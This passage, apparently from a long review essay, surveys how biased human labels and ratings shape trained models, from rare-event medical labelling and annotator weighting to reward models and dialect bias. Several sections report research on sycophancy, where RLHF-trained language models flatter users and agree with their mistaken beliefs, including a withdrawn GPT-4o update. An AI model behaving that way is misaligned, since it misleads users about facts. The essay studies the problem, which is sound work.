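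Considered judgements can also be prejudiced. Agan and colleagues allow for this in their formula by letting b be above zero even in slow settings. Both of their models trained on unhurried choices still favoured the chooser's own group.

### Better labels for rare cases

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a positive case come to expect negatives and miss more of the positives. They tested three changes that the people running a labelling project can make, and trained models on the resulting labels. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students looked for cancerous blood cells in sets of images, only 10% of which showed one. They missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes missed even more.

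The new experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The experiment's 290 participants judged whether images showed cancerous cells. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The rest needed labels, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The team varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

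When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous and annotators answered yes or no, labels pooled from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Neural networks trained on those labels missed 24%, so they inherited most of the bias. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms in both the labels and the models. With the share at 20%, asking for probabilities also reduced misses. An annotator who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be cancerous has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but a rating of 45% still raises the average.

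The third change, recalibration, corrected the ratings afterwards. It converts a probability *p* into a new probability *f* with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The team chose α and β to make ratings of the feedback images match the known answers as closely as possible. In one set of pooled labels, about 75% of the images with ratings between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells. With α = 2 and β = 2.25, for example, the formula would raise a rating of 36% to 75% but leave a rating of 10% almost unchanged.

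When the feedback share was 20%, recalibrating each person's ratings separately raised the share of cancerous cells that individuals missed from 35–40% to about 60%, because each person had seen too few feedback images for a reliable correction. When the team also recalibrated the pooled ratings, the labels missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Models trained on these labels missed fewer cancerous cells than any other models from the 20% condition.

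This experiment is clear evidence that better labelling procedures can produce better models. It does not concern social groups, and the team did not check whether errors were more common for some patients than others. Two of the six researchers have ties to Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs. Content moderators face a similar problem, since most posts are harmless. But recalibration requires a set of cases with trusted answers, and for a disputed label such as "abusive", those answers would come from other people, who may share the annotators' bias.

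### Asking for facts or for verdicts

Another possible way to keep prejudice out of labels is to ask annotators only for facts and then apply the rule to their answers. A school might ask whether an outfit shows a lot of skin instead of whether it breaks the dress code. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features. Some participants, who didn't know the rule, said which features were present, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. There were 2,000 items per rule, and each item received 20 answers of each type.

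The factual questions produced more violations than the verdicts, although the two methods should agree. The difference was less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of the reason may be that errors accumulate across questions. If someone wrongly sees each of three features 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will wrongly see at least one 14% of the time. But people were also less likely to report most individual features when they had to give a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone.

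Models trained on the factual answers inherited this harshness. When researchers tested the models against people's verdicts, those trained on factual answers were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and had higher false positive rates. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20–40% random noise to the labels. This comparison favours the models trained on verdicts, because it treats verdicts as the correct answers. Treating them as correct is reasonable for a company that wants to apply a rule as people would, but not if the verdicts are prejudiced.

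The study provides little evidence about disparity between groups. In a preliminary check on the online comments, the model trained on facts predicted more violations than the model trained on verdicts, by similar amounts for comments that mentioned men (13.5 percentage points) and women (14.6 points). Balagopalan and colleagues argue that factual records can be biased too, as arrest records are. They recommend collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit prejudice, but did not test whether this works.

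### Reminders, cues and corrections

Research on making annotators less prejudiced has mostly examined the labels they produce, not the models trained on those labels. In 2019, Hube and colleagues tested two simple instructions for people who label material on controversial topics. One reminded them that their opinions could affect their answers, and the other asked them to answer as they thought most other workers would. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites the study as evidence that both can reduce bias. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes the second instruction as making labels more consistent, which is a weaker claim. If most workers share a prejudice, or if people merely think they do, asking for the majority's answer will make the labels reflect that prejudice.

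There is less evidence for longer training. A paper in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* suggested adapting techniques from psychology, such as warning labellers about bias or giving them a short break before they start, and asking them to criticise their own labels afterwards. It presented these as ideas to test, and recommended that researchers measure the extra cost, time and burnout.

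Another approach is to tell annotators more about the author. Sap, Card and colleagues told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect and others that its author was probably Black. Both groups called fewer tweets offensive. The experiment had no agreed set of correct answers, so it can't show whether the new labels were more accurate. The team also did not train a model on them.

The formula for the filter's threshold shows why accuracy matters. In the earlier example, annotators wrongly flagged 30% of group B's acceptable posts and missed 5% of the abusive ones, so the filter flagged a kind of post if at least 31% of those posts were abusive. If a cue changed both error rates to 15%, the threshold would rise to 50%, the same as with perfect labels. But if annotators overcorrected, wrongly flagging 5% and missing 30%, the threshold would rise to 69%, and the filter would leave up some kinds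 of post that are mostly abusive.

A cue about race can also trigger the prejudice it is supposed to prevent. In the first film experiment, a reviewer's name shifted people's choices, especially under time pressure, and annotators paid by the item often work fast. Information about dialect seems safer because it gives annotators a reason to reconsider what a word means without asking them to think about the writer's race, although many will still guess it.

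Another option is to let people correct their labels afterwards. Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, found that people notice prejudice in their own decisions more readily when they believe an algorithm made them. Callahan (2024) reports in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* that the team ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. In a typical experiment, participants rated Airbnb listings whose hosts had distinctively Black or white names, then read about research on racial bias in such ratings. They then judged whether bias had affected a set of ratings. Those whose own ratings were labelled as an algorithm's found more bias than those who knew the ratings were theirs.

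In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and they made more corrections when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm. This reduced the actual bias. A labelling project could apply this by training a draft model on each annotator's labels and asking the annotator to correct its output. The method would probably work best for biases that annotators already recognise as wrong, since the experiment's participants had just read about the bias they were looking for. An annotator who thinks a dialect is rude, for example, would see no reason to correct a model that labels it rude.

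## Does it matter who the labellers are?

When annotators' views are hard to correct, a labelling project can change who does the labelling or how much each person's answers count. Many projects use whoever is available. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the people who rated answers for an early Anthropic language model were all based in the US, and 68% were white. A different pool of annotators produces a different model only if people disagree about the task and their disagreements correlate with the traits the project recruits by.

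### How the mix of annotators changes a label

Suppose half of a population is tolerant and half is strict, and that 30% of the tolerant people and 80% of the strict people would call a certain post offensive. That is 55% of the whole population, so a vote of everyone would label the post offensive. But if a project hires two tolerant annotators for every strict one, the expected share falls to 47%, and a majority vote will more often label the post acceptable. This happens even if no annotator makes a mistake, and hiring more annotators in the same proportions makes the result more certain.

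Pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to groups that are too small in their sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the idea to training data. The weight of each group is

weight = share of the population / share of the pool

Here tolerant annotators get a weight of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 and strict ones get 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so PAIR can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. It then rounds each weight to a whole number and includes each label that many times, so every strict annotator's label appears twice.

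| Pool | Tolerant labels | Strict labels | Expected votes for "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the population | 6 | 6 | 6.6 of 12 = 55% |
| Too few strict annotators | 6 | 3 | 4.2 of 9 = 47% |
| The same pool after PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 6.6 of 12 = 55% |

The copies add no information about what other strict people think, and one strict annotator's careless answer now counts double. In this example, the share of votes for "offensive" would typically differ from 55% by about 15 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a pool of 12 different people.

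Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. For each tweet, they started with the share of 12 annotators who had called it offensive. They invented tolerant annotators, who were less likely to call it offensive by a fixed amount, and strict ones, who were more likely to by the same amount. The amount ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on labels from a balanced pool, two unbalanced pools, and an unbalanced pool adjusted with PAIR.

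The models trained on unbalanced pools gave scores that were further from the true share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types of annotator differed more. After PAIR, the scores were about as good as those from the balanced pool. However, the models hardly differed in F1, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. A small shift in a score changes the decision only if the score is near the cut-off, so PAIR would mostly help a platform that uses the scores themselves, such as to choose which posts a person should check.

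The results for hate speech were weaker. Only about 17% of the original labels were positive, and PAIR brought no improvement across the full set of tweets. It did seem to help with the tweets that had divided annotators most evenly.

The simulation also left out the hardest part of the problem, because the team knew each annotator's type and nothing else separated the groups. In a real project, researchers have to guess which traits affect the labels, and weighting by an irrelevant trait doesn't help. For dialect bias, race may be a poor choice, since Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found no significant difference between White and Black annotators. Eckman and colleagues did not measure disparities between groups, so we can't tell from their study whether PAIR makes a filter fairer to the people who write the posts.

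### Asking the people a post is about

*ModelCitizens* tested whether the choice of annotators matters by training the same language model on different people's labels for the same posts. Each of its 6,822 posts mentioned one of eight groups, such as Muslims or women. Three members of the group and three outsiders judged whether the post was toxic to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none.

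| Labels used for training | Agreement with group members on new posts |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

The test set had 669 posts, so the model trained on members' labels got about 19 more right than the model trained on outsiders' labels, and only about two more than the one trained on everyone's. Members' labels also served as the correct answers, which favours the model trained on them. The gain is small given how often the panels disagreed. One likely reason is that two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on many posts, and a model averages out such random disagreement.

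Having many annotators in the pool does not guarantee a group influence either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that language models matched the judgements of the largest demographic group in the pool, with 169 people, least well. The paper suggests that the cause is the web text the models first learned from. If so, recruiting more annotators from that group would do little unless developers also changed this earlier training.

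### Predicting each annotator's answer

A project can keep all of the pool's answers instead of reducing them to one label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for models that learn from disagreement, set two tasks. One was to predict how the labels for an item divide, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The other was to predict the label a particular annotator would give, which also shows who disagrees.

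A model of individual annotators usually has a large part that reads the text in the same way for everyone, and a small part for each person. With only two possible labels, the simplest version would be

P(annotator *j* says "toxic") = logistic(s + bⱼ)

where *s* is the shared score for the text and *bⱼ* is the annotator's tendency to say "toxic". For the same text, the model can therefore predict "toxic" from one annotator and "not toxic" from another.

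*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) applied a three-label version to 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral values such as care and fairness. Adding three numbers per annotator raised the F1 score for individual labels from 62.6 to 66.8 out of 100. Counting how often each annotator used each label did about as well as learning those numbers. A larger version, which could process the text differently for each annotator, reached 72.8.

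But when Ren and colleagues averaged the larger version's 23 predictions to get one label per tweet, it did substantially worse than an ordinary model trained on combined labels. They think this is because it had to guess how annotators would judge tweets on topics they had never seen. Large language models may need less data for this kind of work. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that such models can predict a person's labels from examples in the prompt, without further training.

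### Choosing a jury

Once a model can imitate individual annotators, a designer can choose whose answers count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer fill the 12 seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The software picks annotators from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 randomly chosen juries and takes the median result. The designer can also give women more seats when a comment is about women, or ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

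On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. It therefore represented the groups of annotators more equally, but this does not mean it was equally accurate on comments written by different groups.

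Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The annotators of the original dataset were 74% white, and the share of non-white people was 2.9 times as large on the juries as among those annotators. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. The reversed decisions mostly concerned divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. The juries' decisions also came from a different type of model, so the new mix of annotators may account for only some of the reversals.

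A reversed decision is not necessarily a better one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

### Is disagreement information or error?

These methods assume that annotators' disagreements are worth keeping. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that they are, because a single "correct" label erases the experience of people outside the majority. They also distrust agreement, since annotators in insecure jobs who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants.

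Some labels, however, are wrong. Annotators misread posts, and some click at random to finish sooner. One way to tell these errors from opinions is to check whether a person's answers are predictable, because a stable opinion, unlike a slip, should carry over to new texts. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets about qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, with 147,297 labels in total. The model predicted the labels of new texts much better when it was told which annotator had given them. At least some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between people, though these can include prejudices.

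Keeping all the labels may also fail to preserve unusual opinions. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods for predicting individual annotators' labels on 46 datasets. The methods did worst on annotators who often disagreed with others. On a scale from 1 to 5, predictions for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to disagree than average had a mean squared error about 0.4 higher. Annotators who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict.

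This result could mean that frequent dissenters are careless, and so hard for any method to predict, or that they are sincere and the methods fail to learn their views. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest writing labelling guidelines that increase agreement, but they did not test this.

### What a person's group reveals

Jury learning selects jurors by traits such as race and gender, but a juror does not necessarily speak for everyone who shares those traits. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took a model of 5,002 individual annotators and added parts shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. They then shuffled people between the groups at random. The model predicted toxicity labels no better with the real groups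 than with the shuffled ones (for women, the F1 scores were 62.3 and 62.4). However, it had already learned from each person's own labels, which may have left little for the groups to add.

The 2025 experiments removed that advantage by testing the model on people it had never seen. Adding their age, gender, race and education barely improved on predictions from the text alone. These traits did help with familiar annotators, but mainly those with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits were more useful than annotators' identities.

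Part of the explanation may be that a trait matters only for certain texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language. In the two it analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself once it allowed for differences between individual annotators and texts, but combinations did. In one dataset, for example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. But when the team split another dataset's annotators into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two pools of annotators that look equally representative can therefore produce different labels.

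Even so, a trait that poorly predicts individual answers can decide a majority vote. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another would call a post toxic. Guessing a person's answer from their group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Yet on average, 45% of a pool drawn three-quarters from the first group would call the post toxic, compared with 55% of a pool drawn three-quarters from the second. The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues are therefore a strong argument against guessing what a particular woman thinks from her gender, but a weaker one against PAIR, which needs only a difference between group averages.

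### When to keep the disagreement

A single label makes sense when the answer doesn't depend on who is asked, such as whether a cell is cancerous. Disagreement then suggests a mistake or a difficult image, and the labellers' skill matters more than how representative they are. A single label also makes sense when labellers are applying a written rule. When the question is how people react to something, it makes sense to predict each person's answer separately, as in a filter that users can adjust to their own taste.

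Content moderation needs both diverse opinions and consistent labels. A platform usually has to keep a post up or take it down for everyone, but its rules should reflect more than the opinions of whoever was available to label. It could consult a broad range of people when it writes the rules, then train annotators to apply them consistently. It could also vary the mix of labellers from post to post. Maurer and colleagues suggest asking many women from different backgrounds to label posts that contain slurs against women, and spending less on posts that all groups tend to agree on.

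## What do language models learn from biased preferences?

Annotators can label abuse by following a platform's written rules, but nobody can write a rule that identifies the best answer to everything people ask a chatbot. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a request and two answers and chooses the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters slightly favour some feature, such as agreement with the user or a standard dialect, this training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the language model.

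### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' recorded choices.

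Suppose raters judge answers by their quality, q, but also give a bonus, c, to answers with a certain feature. If f is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, the scores that best fit the choices are

r = q + c × f

The score includes the bonus, and the choices don't show how much of the score reflects quality. For example, if standard English earns a bonus of 0.5, an answer in African American English that is better than a standard English answer by 0.3 still gets the lower score.

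Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when developers train a language model on such scores. The training raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer changes in proportion to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures the training pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker.

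When a user states a mistaken belief, the model can agree or correct the user. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score is higher than the correction's by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

| Training pressure (β) | If it agreed 50% of the time before | If it agreed 10% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
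| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

The raters chose agreement over the correction 55% of the time. A model that started out agreeing 50% of the time also agrees 55% of the time at a pressure of 1, but 88% of the time at a pressure of 10.

Developers can also use the scores without further training by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, even a tiny bonus for agreement decides which one is kept. With four answers to choose from, a model that agrees half the time would then agree 94% of the time, because it would correct the user only if all four answers did.

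Real answers differ in many ways, and raters also reward accuracy, so the bonus for agreeing does not always give an agreeing answer the higher score. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, keeping the highest-scoring of many answers made the model agree with the user's mistake more often, while on the rest it made the model more truthful.

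### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, from data collected by Anthropic. They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used these features to predict the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

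The team also wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. A reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the raters could not look anything up and each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

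However, agreement is often the right response, and preferring it is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases in three sets of comparisons, using a language model to judge the user's claims and the answers.

| Who compared the answers | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin when the user's moral claim was invalid |
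|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Anthropic's data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Users of the website Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column is the share of choices in which the more agreeable answer won, minus the share in which it lost. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't generally prefer flattery, since much of the preference for agreeable answers concerned valid claims. But the Chatbot Arena figure is large, and the numerical example shows that a small preference can be enough.

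In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. Since users' approval had helped to train the model, a trial that measured the same approval was unlikely to expose a bias in it.

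This evidence shows that raters' preferences can distort a model. None of it compares groups of users, so it doesn't show that the distortion harms one group more than another.

### Dialect and stereotypes in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested directly for a group disparity. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to translate all the text into African American English. They then checked how often 17 reward models scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points on the translated text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Given a request for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer that gave away the PIN higher in the translation.

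All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of the same answer. Replies in mainstream English scored higher even when the request was in African American English. The second result isn't obviously harmful, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot as less trustworthy when it used the dialect. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means that people who write in the dialect get worse help.

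The translations may exaggerate both effects. Dialect speakers rated one translation tool's output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. But those texts were mostly social media posts without a request, which reward models rarely see in training.

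Raters' prejudice is only one possible cause. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models, so the models may have had too few examples of it. Bias can also come from the existing language model that developers usually build a reward model from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built from different language models kept different value biases even after training on the same preference data. Better raters would not remove that part of the bias.

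A reward model that does better on standard tests is not necessarily less biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Of 16 models built specifically to score answers, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the opposite. Models with higher scores on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender ones. Several leading models had an average bias close to zero across all types of stereotype because opposite biases cancelled out.

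### Whose preferences do the scores reflect?

Even raters without prejudice may hold opinions that differ from those of the people who will use the model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys covering 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to measure how closely they matched each group's answers. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models (average correlation 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the bias.

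That result fits poorly with the simple theory that models absorb the views of whoever rates them, but it does not show where the pattern came from. A more direct test is to change the raters and train again. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, ran this test on an existing set of comparisons that records who made each one. They drew 145 raters by the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies, so that the panel matched US adults on seven traits, including age, ethnicity and religion. They trained one version of a model on only the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's, giving each rater a weight equal to their chance of selection, much as PAIR weights annotators.

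The team judged the models by how well they followed 75 principles that a separate sample of Americans had helped write. The panel's model came first under all six methods of combining the rankings, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one. This is evidence that the choice of raters affects the finished model. But following the public's principles is different from treating groups equally, and the comparison did not measure disparities between groups.

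*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) varied both the raters and how it handled their disagreements. It collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and found that models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently. Training that kept raters' disagreements reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. That figure is for toxicity overall, so there could still be a gap between groups.

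### Can raters judge better?

Recruiting different people does not help with a bias that most people share. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one person write a request and another rate the answers, because a user who holds a mistaken belief may reward answers that agree with it. The high margin on Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own requests, is consistent with this idea, although the three datasets differ in many other ways. Separating the roles would not eliminate the bias, since the raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had not written the requests and still sometimes chose flattery.

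Instructing the reward model can help, in addition to instructing people. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Selecting answers by the new scores produced less sycophancy than selecting them by the original ones. They also recommend giving raters AI assistance, which might help with misconceptions that people can't check alone. They did not test this, and raters may copy the assistant's suggestions.

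Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the scores instead, by subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the numerical example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the bonus and leave the model agreeing as often as before training. To apply the penalty, developers need to reliably detect both agreement and false beliefs. To penalize standard English in a similar way, they would have to decide how much of its higher score reflects quality. None of these proposals includes a measurement of group bias before and after the change.

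### Feedback from written principles

Developers can also replace many of the raters' choices with those of a language model. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model chooses between two answers by following instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Human judgement then influences the training mainly through the principles.

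The clearest before-and-after measurement of group bias comes from Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, who also produced the principles that Sana and colleagues later used. They asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the team gave each proposal a score:

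consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A proposal needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. One with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller one.

The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. They then asked both models questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, to see whether the models would rely on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions tested, with the largest improvement on disability. It did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics tests.

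This shows that different principles can reduce one kind of group bias, but it doesn't show that public participation caused the reduction. The public's list emphasized impartiality and the needs of disabled people more, but experts could have written the same rules. The model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. If it was generally more likely to answer that it couldn't tell, its bias score would fall on questions with missing information without the model becoming fairer at other tasks, such as judging text in different dialects.

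Principles can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward flattery. They trained a small model with scoring instructions that stressed these values and compared it with one whose instructions played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. When the values were chosen at random, the effect went in either direction.

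### Language models as annotators

AI feedback removes the effects of human raters' moods and haste, and perhaps some of their preference for answers they agree with, though language models have biases of their own. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites research in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that matched their own stance, while advanced language models gave more weight to correctness.

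In Törnberg's experiment, where most language models rated African American English as more toxic, the models also read 15 short self-introductions in both African American and standard English. On average, they called the African American English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and its writer educated 69 points less often. If a developer asked such a model to prefer professional answers, a reward model trained on its choices would probably learn to give standard English a large bonus. The experiment had no human ratings of the same texts, so it can't show whether people would have been less biased.

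Törnberg also gave the models 211 short biographies and changed only the person's name. The differences were much smaller, and on one question they reversed:

| Difference in how often the models said yes | Black rather than white name | African American English rather than standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6 points | −15 points |
| Would you hire this person? | +3 points | −31 points |

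Törnberg suspects that, because auditors often test for discrimination by name in hiring, developers have trained the models to avoid it and have overcorrected. An audit that only swapped names would find a slight advantage for Black applicants and miss a penalty ten times as large for applicants who write in African American English.

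## When do better labels leave the bias in place?

A model trained on error-free labels could still treat groups unequally, because its fairness also depends on who is in the data, what the data record about them and whose decisions put them there. In some of these cases better human judgement does not make the model fairer, and in a few it makes the model less fair.

### Skewed samples

Suppose a word is usually an insult when people in group A use it and usually friendly when people in group B do. To train a filter, a project collects 9,000 posts from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a tenth of each group's posts contain the word. Every label is correct, but the filter can't determine from the rest of a post how its author means the word.

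| Posts containing the word | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 720 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 180 | 90 |

Of these 1,000 posts, 730 are abusive, so the filter gives all 1,000 a score of 0.73, which is above its cut-off of 0.5, and removes them. If every other post is acceptable and stays up, the false positive rate is 180 of 8,280 (2.2%) for group A and 90 of 990 (9.1%) for group B. Collecting equal numbers of posts from the two groups would lower the score to 0.45. The filter would then leave all these posts up, which would end the false positives but let through all the abuse. To tell the two uses of the word apart, the filter needs more information, such as the rest of the conversation.

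A balanced sample can still describe one group less well. Suppose a lender has data on 100 borrowers from each of two groups, and 50 in each group repaid. In group A, 45 of the borrowers who repaid and 5 of those who didn't had good credit files. In group B, where people have borrowed less in the past, the numbers are 30 and 20. If the lender accepts everyone with a good file, it turns away 10% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 40% of those in group B, even though every repayment label is right.

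Sometimes the label is itself a faulty measurement. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood and miss low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained to predict the readings would learn the same error, and retraining annotators wouldn't help because the readings come from a device.

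Remedies for skewed samples don't necessarily work on biased labels either. *How to be fair?* (2024) examined reweighing, which gives extra weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. Reweighing corrected for a skewed sample but not for label bias. Developers therefore need to know which problem they have before they choose a remedy.

### When biased decisions select the data

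Outcome labels raise a stranger possibility. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider police officers who decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. An officer sees some facts that end up in the record, such as a person's age and location, and others that don't, such as nervous behaviour. Biased officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion:

search if P(contraband) ≥ c − τ × R

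Here c is the ordinary threshold, R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one, and τ is the strength of the bias.

Suppose the ordinary threshold is 40%, and 300 Black pedestrians look identical in the record. On the street, officers can see that 100 of them are calm (a 10% chance of carrying contraband), 100 are uneasy (30%) and 100 are behaving suspiciously (50%). The true average is therefore 30%. The last three columns show the scores these pedestrians would get from models trained on three different labels.

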